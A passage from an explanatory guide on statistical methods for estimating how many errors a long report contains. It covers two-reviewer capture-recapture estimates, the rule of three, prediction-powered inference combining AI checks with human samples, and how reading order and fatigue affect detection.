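Every error on the two lists has to be real. A false alarm adds to one reviewer's count but rarely to the overlap, so it raises the estimate. If four of the first reviewer's 24 errors were false alarms that the second reviewer didn't share, the estimate should have been 33 instead of 40. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a computer-checked proof. One list was a complete index of which statements use which others, and the other came from a text search. About 18% of the search's matches were false, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

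### Errors that are hard for everyone

The formula works if one reviewer's finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other will find it too. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are hard for everyone to find. Both reviewers then find mostly the obvious ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the formula underestimates how many errors remain.

El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations show how badly this can mislead. Each document had 30 errors. In the simulations below, each reviewer had a 72% chance of finding an easy error and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

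| Hard errors among the 30 | Errors found by at least one reviewer | Typical estimate of the total | Errors actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 29 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 13 | 18 |

In all three cases, the simple formula gives an estimate of about one remaining error. Chapman's version is only slightly better, with typical estimates of 30, 22 and 14.

Estimates based on real reviewers were also too low. Briand and colleagues used inspections in which NASA professionals had read documents of 16 to 27 pages that described, in ordinary language, what a program should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every pair of reviewers and compared each pair's estimate with the known number. The simple formula was too low by a median of 45%, and in 27 of 139 pairs it gave no estimate because the two reviewers had found no defects in common. With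 three reviewers, the median shortfall was 34%. They advise against relying on such estimates with fewer than four reviewers. With four or more, they recommend versions of the method that allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

Briand and colleagues also tried multiplying the estimate by a factor based on past shortfalls, but this failed with two and three reviewers because the size of the shortfall varied too much between documents. The estimate of 40 errors is therefore best treated as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason for another check, but a low one is weak evidence that the document is free of errors.

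Separating easy errors from hard ones can reduce the bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995), had people look for errors in a text, then grouped the errors by how many people had found them. This improved the estimates, although one grouping method still underestimated the number of errors and another overestimated it. In the market report, it would make sense to estimate mistakes visible on the page, such as wrong totals, separately from those that can be found only by checking a source.

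Reviewers also have to work independently. If they discuss the document first, they will find more of the same errors and the estimate will fall. If one specializes in figures and the other in citations, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. Two AI checkers are a poor pair because their findings may overlap too much. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models that listed the limitations of research papers repeated one another far more than human experts did. Two people may also be less independent than they seem. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviewers of the same scientific paper now make more of the same criticisms than they did before language models were common. Overlap also rose among reviews that a detector didn't flag as AI-written, but the study doesn't establish whether AI use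 caused the increase.

### When the check finds nothing

If a reviewer checks 100 random claims and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%. This limit really applies to errors that the reviewer would have found. If the reviewer finds 60% of errors, the limit on the true rate is 3% divided by 0.6, or 5%:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (claims checked × detection rate)**

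| Detection rate | Limit after 100 claims with no errors found | Claims needed for a 3% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 100 |
| 80% | 3.8% | 125 |
| 60% | 5% | 167 |
| 40% | 7.5% | 250 |

In this calculation, a larger sample can therefore make up for missed errors, but only if someone has measured the detection rate. That measurement is also uncertain. If the 60% comes from finding 12 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 36%, and a cautious reviewer would report a limit of about 8%.

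The adjustment matters most for small samples from the end of a document. If reviewers find no errors in 20 claims from the last segment, the upper limit on the error rate is 15% if they catch every error but almost 38% if they catch only 40% of them, so the 20 checks establish very little.

### Combining an AI check of every claim with a human sample

In a document with 1,000 claims, an AI checker can examine every claim but makes mistakes, while a person may have time to check only 100. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the two. The person checks a random sample of the claims, and the difference between their verdicts and the AI's on that sample corrects the AI's estimate of the whole document's accuracy.

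Suppose the AI checker flags 10% of all claims. In the human-checked sample of 100 claims, it flagged 12, but the person found five errors. The checker therefore overestimated the sample's error rate by seven percentage points, and subtracting seven points from 10% gives an estimated error rate of 3% for all claims.

The estimate is right on average even if the AI checker is inaccurate, but a poor checker makes it less precise. In the previous section's example, the AI flagged 100 of the 1,000 claims, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones. The basic method then has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the human sample alone, because the 70 false alarms add more noise than the 30 correct flags remove.

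*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the AI's verdicts a weight, λ, between ignoring them and trusting them fully:

**estimate = share wrong in the human sample + λ × (share the AI flags in the whole document − share it flags in the sample)**

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the basic method, but the best weight for the example is about 0.29. The person found errors in 5% of the sample, but the sample had a slightly higher share of flagged claims than the whole report, so the estimate falls to 4.4%. The standard error is now 1.8 percentage points, about what 124 human checks would give without AI.

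That saving agrees with a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). Under this rule, the required human sample shrinks by roughly the share of the variation in the human verdicts that the AI's verdicts explain, which is 20% here. A better checker would reduce the sample further. Using the flags to choose which claims the person checks would also reduce it, as in the stratified sample that gave a standard error of 1.4 points. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several AI models. It assigns more human checks where the models leave more uncertainty and uses weights to correct for the uneven sample.

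The method makes three main assumptions: the claims a person checks are chosen at random or with known probabilities, nobody tuned the AI checker on those claims, and the person's verdicts are correct. The last is the hardest to meet in an audit. If the person finds only 60% of the errors, the estimate for the example report will settle around 2.4% instead of 4%, however good the AI checker is.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this assumption by adding a third level. An expert rechecks a random part of the sample that humans reviewed. The differences between the expert's verdicts and the first reviewers' are used to correct the human results, which are then used to correct the AI's. The expert can recheck more of the claims on which the reviewers disagreed, but must also recheck some on which they agreed, since both may have missed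 the same error. In simulations with 50,000 items, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's verdicts alone. But in a single report with an error rate of 4%, 25 rechecked claims would contain one error on average, so planting errors is a more practical way to measure what the first reviewer misses.

An AI checker that is better at spotting errors near the end of a document could create a false trend. Applying the method separately to each part prevents this, because human checks from the last part correct the AI's verdicts there. But Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that with small samples, even the weighted method can do worse than human checks alone. For the weighted method to do better on normally distributed data, the correlation between AI and human verdicts must be at least 0.10 with 100 human checks and 0.24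 with 20. The correlation in the example is 0.44. These thresholds are only a guide, because right-or-wrong verdicts with few errors are far from normally distributed.

### Organizing the reading

Corrections are less important if reviewers miss the same share of errors everywhere. Shuffling the sampled claims is the simplest way to get closer to this. Suppose a reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 40% during a session. If the reviewer checks claims in page order, they miss a larger share of the errors toward the end of the document. In random order, the detection rate averages about 60% in every part, so true error rates of 2% and 4% appear as 1.2% and 2.4%, and the doubling is still visible.

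Checking claims in random order improves the estimate as a matter of arithmetic, but people may check less carefully when they jump around a document. They may also lose the context they need to notice that page 40 contradicts page 8. A reasonable compromise is to check sampled claims against their sources in random order and to look for contradictions in a separate reading from front to back.

If two people review a report, one of them can read the second half first. The table shows the expected results for a hypothetical report with 20 errors in each half. It assumes that each reviewer finds 80% of the errors in the half they read first and 40% of those in the other half, and that, apart from the effect of reading order, whether one reviewer misses an error is unrelated to whether the other does.

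| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the first half | 19 | 18 |
| Errors found in the second half | 13 | 18 |
| Two-reviewer estimate of the total (true total 40) | 36 | 45 |

Reviewers who read in opposite orders find about three more errors than reviewers who read in the same order, and they leave the same number of errors in each half. But their lists also overlap less, which makes the estimate of the total number of errors too high. Estimating the total for each half separately would give 20 errors per half with either arrangement, though each estimate would rest on smaller counts and so be less reliable.

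In English breast screening, experts found no more cancers when the reading order was reversed, but their detection didn't measurably fall during a session, so the new order had little to correct. For documents, the argument for having reviewers read in opposite orders depends on the code review results.

Adding a second reviewer has better support. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a controlled experiment on code inspection in which teams of two found significantly more defects than single inspectors, while teams of four did little better than teams of two. If two reviewers split the work, each should check claims from every part of the report, so that a difference between the reviewers isn't mistaken for a change in accuracy.

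The case for splitting a review into several short assignments is weaker. Longer sessions hardly affected airport screeners' detection unless the workload was high, and Mouthaan and Vitello suggest shorter sections for proofreaders only as an idea to test. Short assignments could still help if reviewers miss errors because they skim, since a reviewer with 20 claims to check has less reason to hurry through the last five than one with 200.

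Breaks helped in Mackworth's clock experiment but not in simulated baggage screening. A reviewer who takes breaks should check the claims in random order, so that those checked just after a break don't all come from the same chapter.
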